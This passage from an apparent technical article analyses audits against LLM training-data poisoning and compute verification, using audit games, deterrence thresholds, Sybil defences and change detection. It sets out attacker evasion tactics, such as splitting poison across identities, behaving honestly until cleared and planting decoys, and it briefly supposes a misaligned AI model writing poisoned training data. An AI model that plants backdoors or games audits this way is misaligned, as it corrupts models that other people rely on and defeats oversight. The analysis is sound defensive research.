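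Cankaya deals with mismatched rounding by recording everything that affects it: the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the machines, and how many requests they processed together. Another computer can then imitate the original order of the sums. He has demonstrated this on a language model with 4 billion parameters while it answered requests, but not during training, and the program is not yet optimised for speed.

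Sampling takes relatively little work at this scale because the number of checks needed for a given bound does not depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. He discusses replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else. These proofs are very slow to produce, but 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all of them passed, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. That could still be nearly 5 million requests, and whether that matters depends on what someone could do with them.

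If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the audit. A replay that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the records. The agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let operators cheat. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical errors beforehand and agree on how to escalate an investigation, but doesn't specify the procedure.

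The proposal is most developed for models that answer requests, where little traffic crosses the boundary of a group of machines. Auditing a training run would require either a boundary around a much larger part of the data centre, perhaps the whole cluster, or devices that can sample the extremely fast connections inside it. The statistics are well understood, but some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet, so the proposal is still a research plan for training.

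### Poison in the declared data

Even a perfect replay shows only that the trainer performed the declared computation on the declared data. In the running example, the developer trains honestly on a corpus that contains 250 poisoned documents. The hashes match, every segment passes, and the auditor's copy of the model has the same backdoor as the original. The volunteers' protocol also fails to detect the poisoning, because a validator who recomputes a gradient on a poisoned document gets the same result as the peer who first computed it and therefore approves it.

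Replay and document checks therefore each catch problems the other can miss. If the trainer secretly used other documents as well, the auditor learns very little about the model from 2,000 clean checks of the declared corpus. The commitment is also useful after an incident, because the trainer can't remove incriminating documents unnoticed before an investigator searches the corpus for a trigger phrase.

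## Attackers who know the audit policy

A replay audit works only if the trainer can't predict which segments the auditor will pick, and the same is true of document checks. Suppose the developer in the running example spends its 2,000 checks on the same 33 contributors every year. An attacker who knows the list will plant poison through other contributors, and the checks will have no chance of finding it. Reading only the first two documents of every delivery also fails, because the attacker can put the poison in later documents.

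An auditor who reads two documents drawn at random from each delivery still has a 40% chance of at least one find, even if all five malicious contributors know the rule. They don't know which two documents will be read, so no place in the delivery is safer than another. As with replays, the draw has to come after the delivery. A program that shuffles deliveries with the same seed every month produces a fixed list, even if the list looks random.

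Random audits don't have to select every vendor with equal probability, though. It makes sense to audit a vendor who supplies a tenth of the corpus more often than one who supplies a thousandth. But if the auditor neglects small vendors too much, the attacker will work through one of them. The auditor can use game theory to calculate the right balance.

### Audit games

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the other, knowing it, chooses its best response. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, used this idea to model a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The defender can audit one of n targets and chooses the probability p_i of auditing each. It also sets a fine x for anyone it catches. The attacker sees all of this and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff:

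$$p_i\,(A_i^{\text{audited}}-x)+(1-p_i)\,A_i^{\text{unaudited}}$$

A_i is what an attack on target i is worth to the attacker before any fine. The defender's own payoff has the same form:

$$p_i\,D_i^{\text{audited}}+(1-p_i)\,D_i^{\text{unaudited}}-a\,x$$

If the audit misses an attack, outsiders such as journalists expose it later, and it hurts the defender more than if the audit had caught it. The last term is the defender's loss from being strict. The defender incurs this loss even if it catches nobody, because employees who fear heavy fines may work less well.

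To find the best policy, the defender solves one problem per target:

1. Assume that the attacker will choose target 1.
2. Find the audit probabilities and the fine that give the defender the highest payoff, on the condition that no other target is more attractive to the attacker than target 1.
3. Do the same for every other target and keep the best of the n solutions.

With a fixed fine, step 2 is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. It becomes harder when the defender also chooses the fine, because the conditions then multiply two unknowns, p_i and x. Repeatedly halving the range of possible fines can miss the best one, since the defender's payoff may rise and fall several times as the fine grows. Blocki and colleagues showed that, apart from two special cases that are easy to solve separately, the optimum leaves every target other than the one under attack either equally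 attractive to the attacker or unaudited. This reduces each problem to a few equations that a computer can solve to any desired accuracy in reasonable time.

### Making the attacker indifferent

Suppose a developer can audit one of two vendors each month. Vendor A supplies most of the data, so if an attack through A goes unnoticed, the attacker gains 3 and the developer loses 3. If an attack through vendor B goes unnoticed, the attacker gains 1 and the developer loses 1. If the developer audits the vendor that the attacker used, the developer loses nothing, and the attacker gains nothing and pays a fine of 1.

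Let p be the probability of auditing A and 1 − p the probability of auditing B. An attack through A is worth 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p to the attacker, and an attack through B is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The two are equal at p = 2/3.

| Probability of auditing A | Attack through A gains | Attack through B gains | Attacker chooses | Developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | A | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Either | 0.67 (B) or 1 (A) |
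| 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | B | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | B | 1 |

The developer does best by auditing A with probability p = 2/3, which makes the attacker indifferent between the vendors. If the developer audits A less often, the attacker chooses A. Auditing A more often leaves B with less protection than it could have. Blocki and colleagues assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, which here is B. A cautious developer would audit A slightly more than two-thirds of the time, so that the attacker strictly prefers B.

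In this example, the fine of 1 only reduces the developer's loss from 0.75 to 0.67. Without the fine, the attacker is indifferent at p = 3/4. The fine is therefore worse than none if being strict causes the developer more than about 0.08 in other losses.

The attacker still expects to gain 1/3, so the policy only reduces the damage. Blocki and colleagues also let the attacker stay away, which they model as a dummy target worth nothing. To make staying away at least as good as attacking, the developer would have to audit A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/2. That adds up to 1.25 audits a month, but the developer can do only one. The developer would need more auditors or a higher fine, and a fine of about 1.73 would be enough.

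### Several inspectors with different skills

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several inspectors, each of whom can audit at most one target and only certain kinds of target. For example, a developer might employ ten auditors, only one of whom can read code. If three vendors supply code, the vendors' audit probabilities can add up to at most 1, even if the other nine auditors are idle.

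For any group of inspectors, the audit probabilities of the targets that only they can audit can't add up to more than the number of inspectors in the group. Blocki and colleagues proved that any probabilities that meet this limit for every group can be turned into a random rota that sends each inspector to one permitted target at a time.

The number of such limits can grow exponentially with the number of inspectors, but it stays small if the targets fall into a few types or if separate teams audit separate targets. In a test with 200 targets and 100 inspectors, using these limits cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81.

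The defender can also set a different fine for each target. The optimal fine for the target under attack is then always zero, because fines only deter the attacker from choosing the other targets. This looks odd as a policy for training data, and it follows from the assumption that the attacker will attack something.

### When cheating does not pay

Deterrence aims higher, at making every attack a losing bet. Let G be what a successful attack is worth and L what the attacker loses when caught, including the gain if the auditor takes it away. If p is the probability of being caught, the attacker expects G − pL. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

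$$p>\frac{G}{L}$$

For vendor A above, G is 3 and L is 3 + 1 = 4, which gives the threshold of 3/4.

In the running example, p is the probability that the checks expose a given malicious contributor. With two random checks per contributor, p is 9.8%, which deters anyone who would lose more than about 10.3 times what they would gain. A vendor that would lose a $200,000 contract should therefore refuse any bribe below about $19,500. Under the deep plan, with 59 checks on each of 33 random contributors, p is 3.1%, so the loss would have to be about 32 times the gain. Spreading the checks is better both for deterrence and for finding one malicious contributor.

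Deterrence can require far fewer checks than detection. If the penalty for being caught is 21 times the gain from cheating, a 5% chance of exposure is enough to deter contributors, and one check per contributor provides it. Those checks use half the budget, whereas exposing nearly all five culprits took 59,000 checks. But the calculation assumes that contributors know the probabilities, believe them, and care only about their average outcome.

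### Auditing a population that reports on itself

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits of many people at once. Each person has a true type, reports a type, and receives a payment that depends on the report. One example is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can't verify every claim. A developer has a similar problem if it pays more for human-written text than for machine-written text and lets vendors label their own deliveries.

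The authority, called the principal in the paper, commits to an audit probability p_k for each possible report k. A false report k earns pay(k) − p_k·pen(k) on average, where pen(k) is the penalty, and an honest report earns its normal payment. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own report. A policy can have several equilibria, so Das and colleagues judge each policy by the one worst for the principal and look for the policy that does best by that measure. This is more cautious than the tie-breaking rule in *Audit Games*.

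Their smallest example has two equally common types, which could be vendors with machine-written text and vendors with human-written text. The developer pays 1 for machine text and 2 for human text. A vendor caught labelling machine text as human pays a penalty of 4. Correctly labelled text is worth 3 to the developer if it is machine-written and 4 if it is human-written, and mislabelled text is worth nothing. Each audit costs 1. No vendor gains by labelling human text as machine-written, so the developer audits only text labelled as human.

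A vendor earns 2 − 4p from a false claim and 1 from an honest one. The two are equal at p = 1/4, which is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4. The developer's average payoff per vendor is p if every vendor with machine text lies, and (4 − p)/2 if all are honest.

| Audit probability for the higher claim | Vendors with machine text | Developer's payoff per vendor |
|---|---|---|
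| 0.24 | Lie | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | Indifferent | 0.25 at worst |
| 0.26 | Honest | 1.87 |
| 0.50 | Honest | 1.75 |
| 1.00 | Honest | 1.50 |

This game has no exact optimum. As the developer lowers p toward 1/4, the payoff rises toward 15/8, or 1.875, but at exactly 1/4 everybody may lie, and the worst-case payoff is 0.25. Das and colleagues therefore look for policies whose payoffs come as close to the limit as desired.

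In practice, the jump at the threshold matters more than the missing optimum. A developer who audits at 0.26 gets almost the best possible result, but if vendors believe the penalty will be 3.8 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.263 and they all lie. It is sensible to leave a generous margin, because the developer loses only about 0.12 per vendor by auditing twice as much as necessary, but 1.6 by auditing slightly too little.

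With more than two types, all liars make whichever false claim is most profitable, and everyone whose honest payment is higher than that profit tells the truth. To hold the profit from false claim k down to u, the principal needs the audit probability

$$p_k=\frac{\text{pay}(k)-u}{\text{pen}(k)}$$

Higher claims usually need more audits, and the lowest claims need none. When there are m types, the algorithm searches about m² candidate policies. If the mix of types is unknown and changes from round to round, a bandit rule can choose among these candidates, and its average shortfall per round against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero.

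The best policy sometimes allows some false claims. In simulations with three types, when most people really had the highest type, the principal did best by letting everyone claim it, because auditing so many honest claims would have cost more than accepting the few false ones. That may be reasonable when the risk is overpaying for text, but not when a few false claims can create a backdoor.

Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never hurts the principal, because fewer audits then achieve the same deterrence. In the vendor example, a penalty of 8 would lower the threshold to 1/8. The result depends on their assumption that audits are always right, and they leave audits with errors to future work. If audits sometimes flag honest vendors, doubling the penalty also doubles what a wrongly flagged vendor loses.

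When the audit budget is fixed, widespread lying lowers each vendor's chance of being audited, which can make lying worthwhile. A developer that can buy as many audits as it likes doesn't face this risk. Suppose a developer can audit 200 of 1,000 vendors, and vendors gain by falsely claiming the higher type only if their chance of being audited is below 25%. If all the vendors are honest, 500 claim the higher type and the developer can audit 40% of them, so lying isn't worthwhile. If all 1,000 claim it, the developer can audit only 20%, so lying is worthwhile. Either situation can sustain itself. To rule out the second, the developer needs the capacity for more than 250 audits, although it would carry out only about 125 once everyone was honest. A developer that cuts its audit team to match the current workload may therefore lose the deterrent.

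### Why adaptive policies add nothing here

Das and colleagues also consider adaptive policies, in which the principal sees how many people made each claim before setting the audit probabilities. These policies are no better than fixed ones.

People respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing. Any rule the principal announces produces one set of probabilities in equilibrium, and everyone's report is a best response to those probabilities. The same reports would be an equilibrium if the principal had fixed those probabilities in advance, so an adaptive rule can't create any behaviour that a fixed policy couldn't.

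It can, however, rule out bad equilibria. In the vendor example, the developer could announce that it will audit a quarter of the higher claims if exactly half of the vendors make them, and every claim otherwise. Mass lying would then trigger full audits and become unprofitable, so the developer would get exactly 15/8. But a fixed policy slightly above 1/4 can get the developer arbitrarily close to 15/8, so the advantage is negligible.

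The proof assumes that no single person's report noticeably changes the overall distribution, which is plausible for 1,000 contributors but not for a dozen vendors. It also assumes that the penalty rises no faster than the payment in proportional terms, as when the penalty is a multiple of the payment plus a fixed amount.

The result is consistent with the proven gains from sequential testing, because "adaptive" has a different meaning in each case. A sequential test adapts to the results of earlier audits, while the policies in this model adapt only to the distribution of reports. In the model, one audit settles whether a report is false, so auditing the same person again would have no value.

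### Attackers with little to lose

The deterrence condition is easiest to meet when the attacker has a contract, a reputation or a job to lose. An anonymous commenter on a website has none of these. If the developer finds the planted text, the commenter loses only the text and the effort that went into it. With c for the cost of that effort, the attack pays as long as (1 − p)G is greater than c, so deterrence requires

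$$p>1-\frac{c}{G}$$

If planting the text costs $10 and the backdoor is worth $10,000 to the attacker, the developer would have to catch 99.9% of such attempts to make them unprofitable. A developer who could do that would have little need for deterrence, because it would already be stopping almost every attack.

A deposit could replace the missing penalty for contributors who want to be paid. With two checks per contributor, it would have to be about ten times what an attack is worth. Many honest annotators couldn't afford that, and the developer can't ask for a deposit from people whose web pages it has copied.

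A state has a lot to lose if others can prove it was behind an attack, but it can work through a front company that takes the blame. Suppose investigators can trace only one exposed attack in five to the state behind it. Two checks per contributor then lead to a penalty for the state in only about 2% of attacks, so the loss would have to be more than 50 times the gain to deter it. The gain from a backdoor in a widely used model could also be far larger than any commercial penalty.

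Some attackers may not care about being caught. Examples might include an employee who is about to leave the country, or a misaligned AI model that writes training data and places no value on what happens after it is discovered. Auditing wouldn't deter such attackers, so it would be useful only for finding and removing the poisoned data.

If penalties deter attacks through vendors, an attacker who can choose will move to the anonymous web, just as the attacker in the two-vendor example moved to B. The developer should therefore spend relatively more of its budget on sources where it can't punish anyone, even if it has found fewer attacks there in the past.

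### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers use the term "covert adversaries" for attackers who cheat only if they expect to get away with it. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied secure computation, in which parties who distrust each other calculate a joint result without revealing their private data. Earlier protocols assumed that parties were either semi-honest, meaning they follow the rules but try to learn what they can, or malicious, meaning they may do anything. Protocols for semi-honest parties are efficient but give weak protection, and those for malicious parties were usually too inefficient to use.

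Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary is between the semi-honest and malicious adversaries. It may break any rule, but the protocol guarantees that honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. Cheating can still succeed, but it is risky. The protocol's designer can choose ε to suit what the parties stand to gain and lose.

Their protocol resembles a replay audit. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation. The other opens all but one at random, checks them, and uses the last. If one copy is faulty, it escapes inspection only when it happens to be the one left over. With ℓ copies and each input bit split into m random pieces to stop a related attack, the deterrence factor is

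$$\varepsilon=\left(1-\frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1-2^{-m+1}\right)$$

Three copies and three pieces give 50%, and ten of each give about 90%. One of the best protocols against malicious parties at the time needed a value of at least 680 for a parameter with a similar role.

In the strongest version of the model, a cheater who is caught learns nothing, while in a weaker version the cheater keeps what it learned. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. With ε = 50%, the deterrence condition requires a penalty larger than the gain if a caught cheater loses the gain, and more than twice the gain if the cheater keeps it.

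A large penalty usually requires proof that convinces outsiders. In the original covert model, a party who detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this prevents the use of covert protocols in many practical settings. In *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi added an unforgeable certificate of cheating that anyone can check. They argue that the fear of public humiliation or legal trouble makes even a small deterrence factor enough. A replay audit can provide similar proof, because a judge can repeat the disputed segment. A poisoned document is weaker evidence, since the vendor can blame a bad translation or a careless subcontractor.

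### Does this make verification cheap?

Cankaya's proposal for checks between rival states relies on the covert model. A state that wants to stay in the agreement has to remain hidden every time it breaks the rules, while an openly hostile state could attack the system repeatedly. He concludes that covert adversaries are far easier to defend against, because random samples need to catch only one violation. If 0.1% of an operator's requests break the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

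Readers of his draft objected that this works only if a flag reliably means cheating. The proposal uses AI inspectors to judge what a computation was for, and these will sometimes flag innocent work. A cheater can therefore keep its violations about as rare as the false flags and wait for the auditors to get used to dismissing flags.

False flags greatly increase the number of checks needed. Suppose the inspectors also flag 0.1% of honest requests. In 3,000 checks, an honest operator averages three flags and the cheating one averages six. To accuse honest operators no more than 5% of the time, the auditor must require at least seven flags, and the cheater reaches seven only 39% of the time. Restoring a 95% chance of catching the cheater takes about 17,000 checks, nearly six times as many.

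False flags also weaken deterrence directly, because honest contributors sometimes pay the penalty too. If audits lead to a penalty for a malicious contributor with probability d and for an honest one with probability f, the condition becomes

$$d-f>\frac{G}{L}$$

With the error rates used earlier for document checks, two checks flag a malicious contributor 10.6% of the time and an honest one 2.0% of the time. The required penalty rises only from 10.3 to 11.6 times the gain, but about 20 honest contributors would pay it in every round. Few vendors would sign such a contract, so the developer would have to reduce the penalty or confirm each flag by another method before imposing it.

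Cankaya's claim therefore holds for replays that match exactly, but it holds for document checks and judgments about a computation's purpose only after a reliable second check has removed most of the false flags.

### Should the developer publish its policy?

Blocki and colleagues argue for audit policies that work even if everyone knows them, as good ciphers do. Attackers can often learn a policy by watching who gets audited or from a former employee. A developer who plans for an informed attacker loses nothing when the policy leaks. In Blocki and colleagues' model, a defender who publicly commits to a policy also does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose without seeing the other's choice.

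Deterrence is another reason for the developer to publish the audit policy. A contributor who doesn't know about the audits acts as if there were no chance of being caught, so secret audits can't discourage attackers, although they can still find them.

The developer can publish the audit probabilities and penalties while keeping each random draw secret until the contributors have delivered their work. The details of a suspicion score are harder to decide on, because an attacker who knows them can try to score low. With the watchlist from the running example, which normally contains 60% of malicious contributors and 5% of honest ones, the chance of at least one find depends on whether the attackers can avoid the list:

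| Use of the 2,000 checks | Attackers cannot avoid the list | All five avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| All on the watchlist | 97% | 0% |
| Half on the watchlist, half spread over everyone | 92% | 23% |
| All spread over everyone | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the checks lowers the chance of a find by only five percentage points if the score stays secret, and it leaves some chance of a find if the score leaks. The split is the best of these plans when the probability that attackers can avoid the list is between about 17% and 75%. It makes sense to keep the score's details secret, but not to spend the whole budget on checks that depend on that secrecy.

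Contributors also have to believe that the developer follows its published policy. Once deterrence works, the audits find nothing, and a manager may conclude that they are a waste of money. If the developer quietly stops auditing, it saves money until contributors notice. An outside accountant could confirm each year how many audits the developer carried out, without revealing whom it audited or how the score works.

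## Attackers who split up, wait or learn from past audits

An attacker who knows the audit policy can pick the least audited source. They can also spread their poison over more identities, behave honestly until the auditor has cleared them, or learn from past audits. Each of these last three tactics defeats some audit methods and barely affects others.

### Splitting the poison

In the running example, five contributors hide 50 poisoned documents each. Suppose one attacker controls all five and instead uses 25 of the 1,000 identities, with ten poisoned documents in each delivery. The corpus still contains 250 poisoned documents, so 2,000 random checks still find at least one with probability 39.4%. Reading two documents from every contributor also works about as well as before. Scans of the finished model and replays of random training segments don't depend on the number of identities.

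With the deep plan of 59 checks on each of 33 contributors, the chance of at least one find even rises, from 15% to 31%, because fewer checks go to catching the same culprit again.

Splitting works against methods that have to convict a contributor on the strength of unreliable checks. With the error rates used earlier, checks flag 1% of an honest contributor's documents. They flag 5.45% of the documents from a contributor with 50 poisoned ones, but only 1.89% if there are ten. The base rate π rises fivefold, which helps the auditor, but the evidence per check, D(P0||P1), falls by a factor of 11. The minimum cost of a sequential search, roughly 1/(πD), therefore more than doubles:

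| Identities | Poisoned documents each | D(P0‖P1) | 1/(πD), erring checks | Average search if checks never err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.0286 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.0026 | 15,500 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.00078 | 25,700 | 4,000 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.000038 | 106,000 | 4,000 |

When two flag rates are close, the evidence from each check shrinks with the square of the gap between them. Halving the poison per identity then cuts that evidence to a quarter but only doubles the base rate. The last column stays constant because, with error-free checks, finding a single poisoned document is enough to identify an attacker, however few others that contributor supplied.

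The Wald test that needed about 105 checks to clear an honest contributor would now need about 1,160, which is more than the 1,000 documents each contributor supplied.

Dorfman's group testing scheme needs about 305 tests instead of 139, because more pools contain a culprit. Group tests may also miss culprits, because a pool with one culprit contains only ten poisoned documents, which may be far too few to produce a detectable backdoor.

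Splitting an attack across several identities weakens suspicion scores less. If a score flags 96% of poisoned documents and 0.61% of honest ones, as Telltale did in one photograph experiment, a malicious identity gets about 16 flags and an honest one about six. An auditor who investigates everyone with at least 15 flags would catch about 16 of the 25 malicious identities and also investigate one or two honest contributors. In practice, honest contributors vary more than this calculation allows.

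Removing one identity also takes only ten poisoned documents out of the corpus, instead of 50. To get down to 100 poisoned documents, which were too few for the attack to work in the pretraining experiments, the developer must remove 15 of the 25 identities instead of three of the five.

The best way to deal with an attacker who splits up across several identities is to confirm suspicions about documents rather than contributors. If a second, independent kind of check can establish that a flagged document is poisoned, it doesn't matter how many others came from the same source. A confirmed document may also reveal the trigger phrase, which auditors can then search for in the documents from every identity.

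An attacker can also divide its poison between stages of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that attacks which looked negligible when assessed one stage at a time could succeed in combination.

### What identity checks add

Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many identities. Identity checks can make each additional identity harder to obtain, though they don't make poisoned documents easier to recognise. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two such barriers, identity registers and limits on how many newcomers may join in each round. If a developer admits five new contributors a month, an attacker would need at least five months to get 25 new identities in.

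Identity checks can also show that several accounts belong together, for example because they share a bank account. The auditor can then treat the 25 identities as one contributor with 25,000 documents. At the earlier error rates, convicting that contributor takes about 2,200 checks on average. That exceeds the whole budget, but a single identity's 1,000 documents would usually be too few to convict it at all. After one confirmed find, the auditor can also remove all 250 poisoned documents instead of ten.

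A developer that can't reliably verify contributors' identities can look for contributors who behave alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that compares clients' model updates. The paper reports that FoolsGold worked even when fake clients outnumbered honest ones, and that it outperformed earlier defences when attackers mixed in honest data or added noise. The method assumes that updates from one attacker resemble each other much more than honest updates do. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold has to compare every pair of clients, so doubling the number of clients quadruples the work.

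*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who can alter each identity's update separately so that the updates don't look alike. Its system therefore discards updates from any identity not authorised in a register. Such a register is feasible for hospitals but not for everyone who writes on the public web. Identity checks therefore make splitting up harder mostly among vendors and annotators, and even there an attacker can hire real people with genuine identity documents.

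### Waiting until after the audit

The series of sequential tests drops a contributor as soon as the evidence leans towards honesty, and does not check them again. This is efficient if contributors never change, but a contributor who delivers clean work until the auditor clears them and then starts poisoning the data faces no further checks.

A watchlist based on past audits has a similar weakness, because a clean record moves an attacker who waits down the list. A group test clears only the material that was in the pool. Random checks on every new delivery work as well as before, because the contributor's record doesn't affect the draw. In experiments by Gorbunov and colleagues, malicious peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps before attacking, and the random validators still caught them.

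So a developer should clear deliveries rather than contributors. The developer also needs a way to notice when a contributor's flag rate changes. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum).

An ordinary running likelihood ratio lets honest work build up credit. In the running example, 500 checks of an honest contributor lower its logarithm by about 14 on average. If the contributor then poisons 5% of its documents, another 290 checks or so are needed just to get back to the starting point. CUSUM prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero:

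$$W_{n+1}=\max\left(0,\;W_n+\log\frac{P_1(y_{n+1})}{P_0(y_{n+1})}\right),\qquad W_0=0$$

Each flagged document adds 1.70 to the score and each unflagged one subtracts 0.046, but the score never falls below zero. The auditor raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold b. The score keeps returning to zero before the change and tends to climb afterwards.

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM for quality control in factories but did not prove it was the best rule. Gary Lorden later proved that its worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay. Both proofs assume that checks are independent and that the flag rates before and after the change are known.

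### Delay against false alarms

A lower threshold detects the change sooner but also accuses more honest contributors. If α is the false-alarm rate, so that an honest contributor triggers one alarm in every 1/α checks on average, the delay is roughly

$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D(P_1\|P_0)}$$

The divergence now has the malicious hypothesis first, because what matters is how fast evidence accumulates once the contributor has changed. For the running example, the formula gives these delays:

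| Honest checks per false alarm | Delay if 5% of documents are poisoned | Delay if 1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 checks | 2,200 checks |
| 10,000 | 190 checks | 2,900 checks |
| 100,000 | 240 checks | 3,600 checks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 47 checks to the delay at the higher dose. The last column covers an attacker that both waits and splits its poison.

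These delays are measured in checks on a single contributor, so they become long when there are 1,000 contributors. If the developer can run 2,000 checks a month and spreads them evenly, each contributor gets two a month, and a delay of 190 checks lasts nearly eight years. CUSUM is practical for a few large vendors or for an automatic score that covers every document, but not for human checks on all 1,000 contributors.

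### Random revisits

If an auditor revisits contributors on a fixed rota, a contributor that knows its next audit is ten months away can poison its deliveries until then. If the auditor instead revisits each contributor with probability 10% every month, the contributor can't predict its next audit from the date of its last one. An attack that lasts one month then has a 10% risk of being audited, instead of none.

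A disadvantage of random revisits is that a contributor has a 35% chance of going ten months without an audit, whereas the rota audits everybody within that time. A developer can combine the two by setting a maximum interval between audits and adding random audits before it expires.

Several rules use the results of earlier checks to choose which source to watch. *FAST* (2026) reviews some that watch one source until it looks unchanged or they reach a sample limit, then move to another. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) focuses on the most informative sources but always reserves a small share of its checks for exploration.

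Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, let that share shrink over time, and their auditor doesn't need to know how bad the changed source will be. With M sources, the probability of a random check at time t is

$$\varepsilon_t=\min\left(1,\frac{M}{(t-\hat\nu)^{1/3}}\right)$$

where ν̂ is the most likely time of the change so far. All other checks go to the source with the strongest evidence of a change.

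Their bounds show that the delay approaches the shortest possible one as false alarms become extremely rare. With 1,000 contributors, however, the formula keeps every check random until a billion checks after the estimated change, so the rule amounts to plain random checking. With twelve vendors, targeted checks start to replace random ones after 1,728 checks, which makes the rule a serious option.

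The delay bound also covers only a source that is bad from the first check, which Kartzman and colleagues use as a stand-in for sources that turn bad later. This simplification is reasonable for CUSUM on a single source, where an immediate change is the worst case, but with many sources it leaves out an attacker who waits before turning bad.

*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random exploration with upper confidence bounds and allows any number of sources to change at once. It proves a similar long-run guarantee and reports shorter delays than earlier methods in simulations on synthetic data.

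### Steering a rule that learns

A developer might use a bandit rule to decide which groups of contributors to check more often. Ordinary bandit rules assume that each group has a fixed share of poisoned documents, but an attacker who can see audit results can change those shares. A vendor may learn about an audit from a query or a withheld payment. The attacker can then leave a group where audits have found poisoned documents, or plant obvious decoys in another group to draw checks there.

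An attacker who uses decoys gives up something now to gain later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study long-lived opponents who act this way to mislead a defender who learns. They design rules for short-sighted opponents that also tolerate misleading responses. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models of human attackers for ignoring how people adapt after an attack succeeds or fails.

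Adversarial bandit rules drop the assumption that payoffs are stable. The best known is EXP3:

1. Give every option the same weight.
2. Draw an option at random, with a probability that rises with its weight.
3. Observe the loss from that option only, and divide it by the probability of the draw, so that rarely chosen options get a fair estimate.
4. Reduce the option's weight according to this estimated loss, and repeat.

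Because EXP3 always draws at random, an attacker can't know the next choice even if it knows all the weights. The usual measure of success is regret, the rule's total loss minus the loss of the best single option in hindsight. If losses lie between 0 and 1, EXP3's expected regret over T rounds with k options is at most

$$\sqrt{7\,T\,k\ln k}$$

The average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever sequence of losses the attacker chooses.

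That guarantee is almost useless in the running example. Suppose the developer divides the contributors into ten groups of 100 and counts a loss of 1 for every check that finds nothing. Over 2,000 checks, the bound allows an average regret of 0.28 per check. Even if all five culprits were in one group, a check there would succeed only 0.25% of the time. The allowed regret is therefore more than 100 times the most the rule could gain by finding that group.

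### When the attacker reacts

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes a deeper flaw in regret. Regret compares the rule's choices with a different choice in each round but keeps the opponent's behaviour as it was. An opponent who reacts to audits would have behaved differently if the audits had been different.

Suppose a developer audits either vendor A or vendor B each month. An attacker poisons A's delivery whenever the developer did not audit A the month before. Each attack causes a loss of 1, and auditing A in the same month is too late to prevent it. Each audit of B recovers 0.1 in minor billing errors. The developer has never audited A, and audits B every month for a year.

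| Comparison over 12 months | Developer's loss |
|---|---|
| Audit B every month, as the developer did | 10.8 |
| Audit A every month, with the attacks held fixed | 12 |
| Audit A every month, with the attacker reacting | 1 |

Regular audits of A would have prevented every attack after the first month. Yet by ordinary regret, which compares the first row with the second, the developer made the best possible choice. Because the audits of A would have found nothing, a learning rule can easily miscount successful deterrence as wasted effort.

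Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the first row with the third. Let f_t be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the choices X₁ to X_t made so far. Policy regret is

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\right]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\ldots,y)$$

Ordinary regret has f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y) in the second sum, so only the latest choice changes. In the example, ordinary regret is 0 and policy regret is 9.8. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

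No rule can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who responds only to the player's first choice. If that choice was a particular option y, the player loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise loses nothing. Later choices don't affect the losses, so ordinary regret is zero. But a player who picks y first with probability p loses about pT on average over T rounds, and would have lost nothing by always playing another option.

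An opponent can also exploit EXP3 in particular by copying its calculations and setting the loss of each option equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all options equally often and keeps losing, while a player who stayed with any one option would lose very little per round in the long run.

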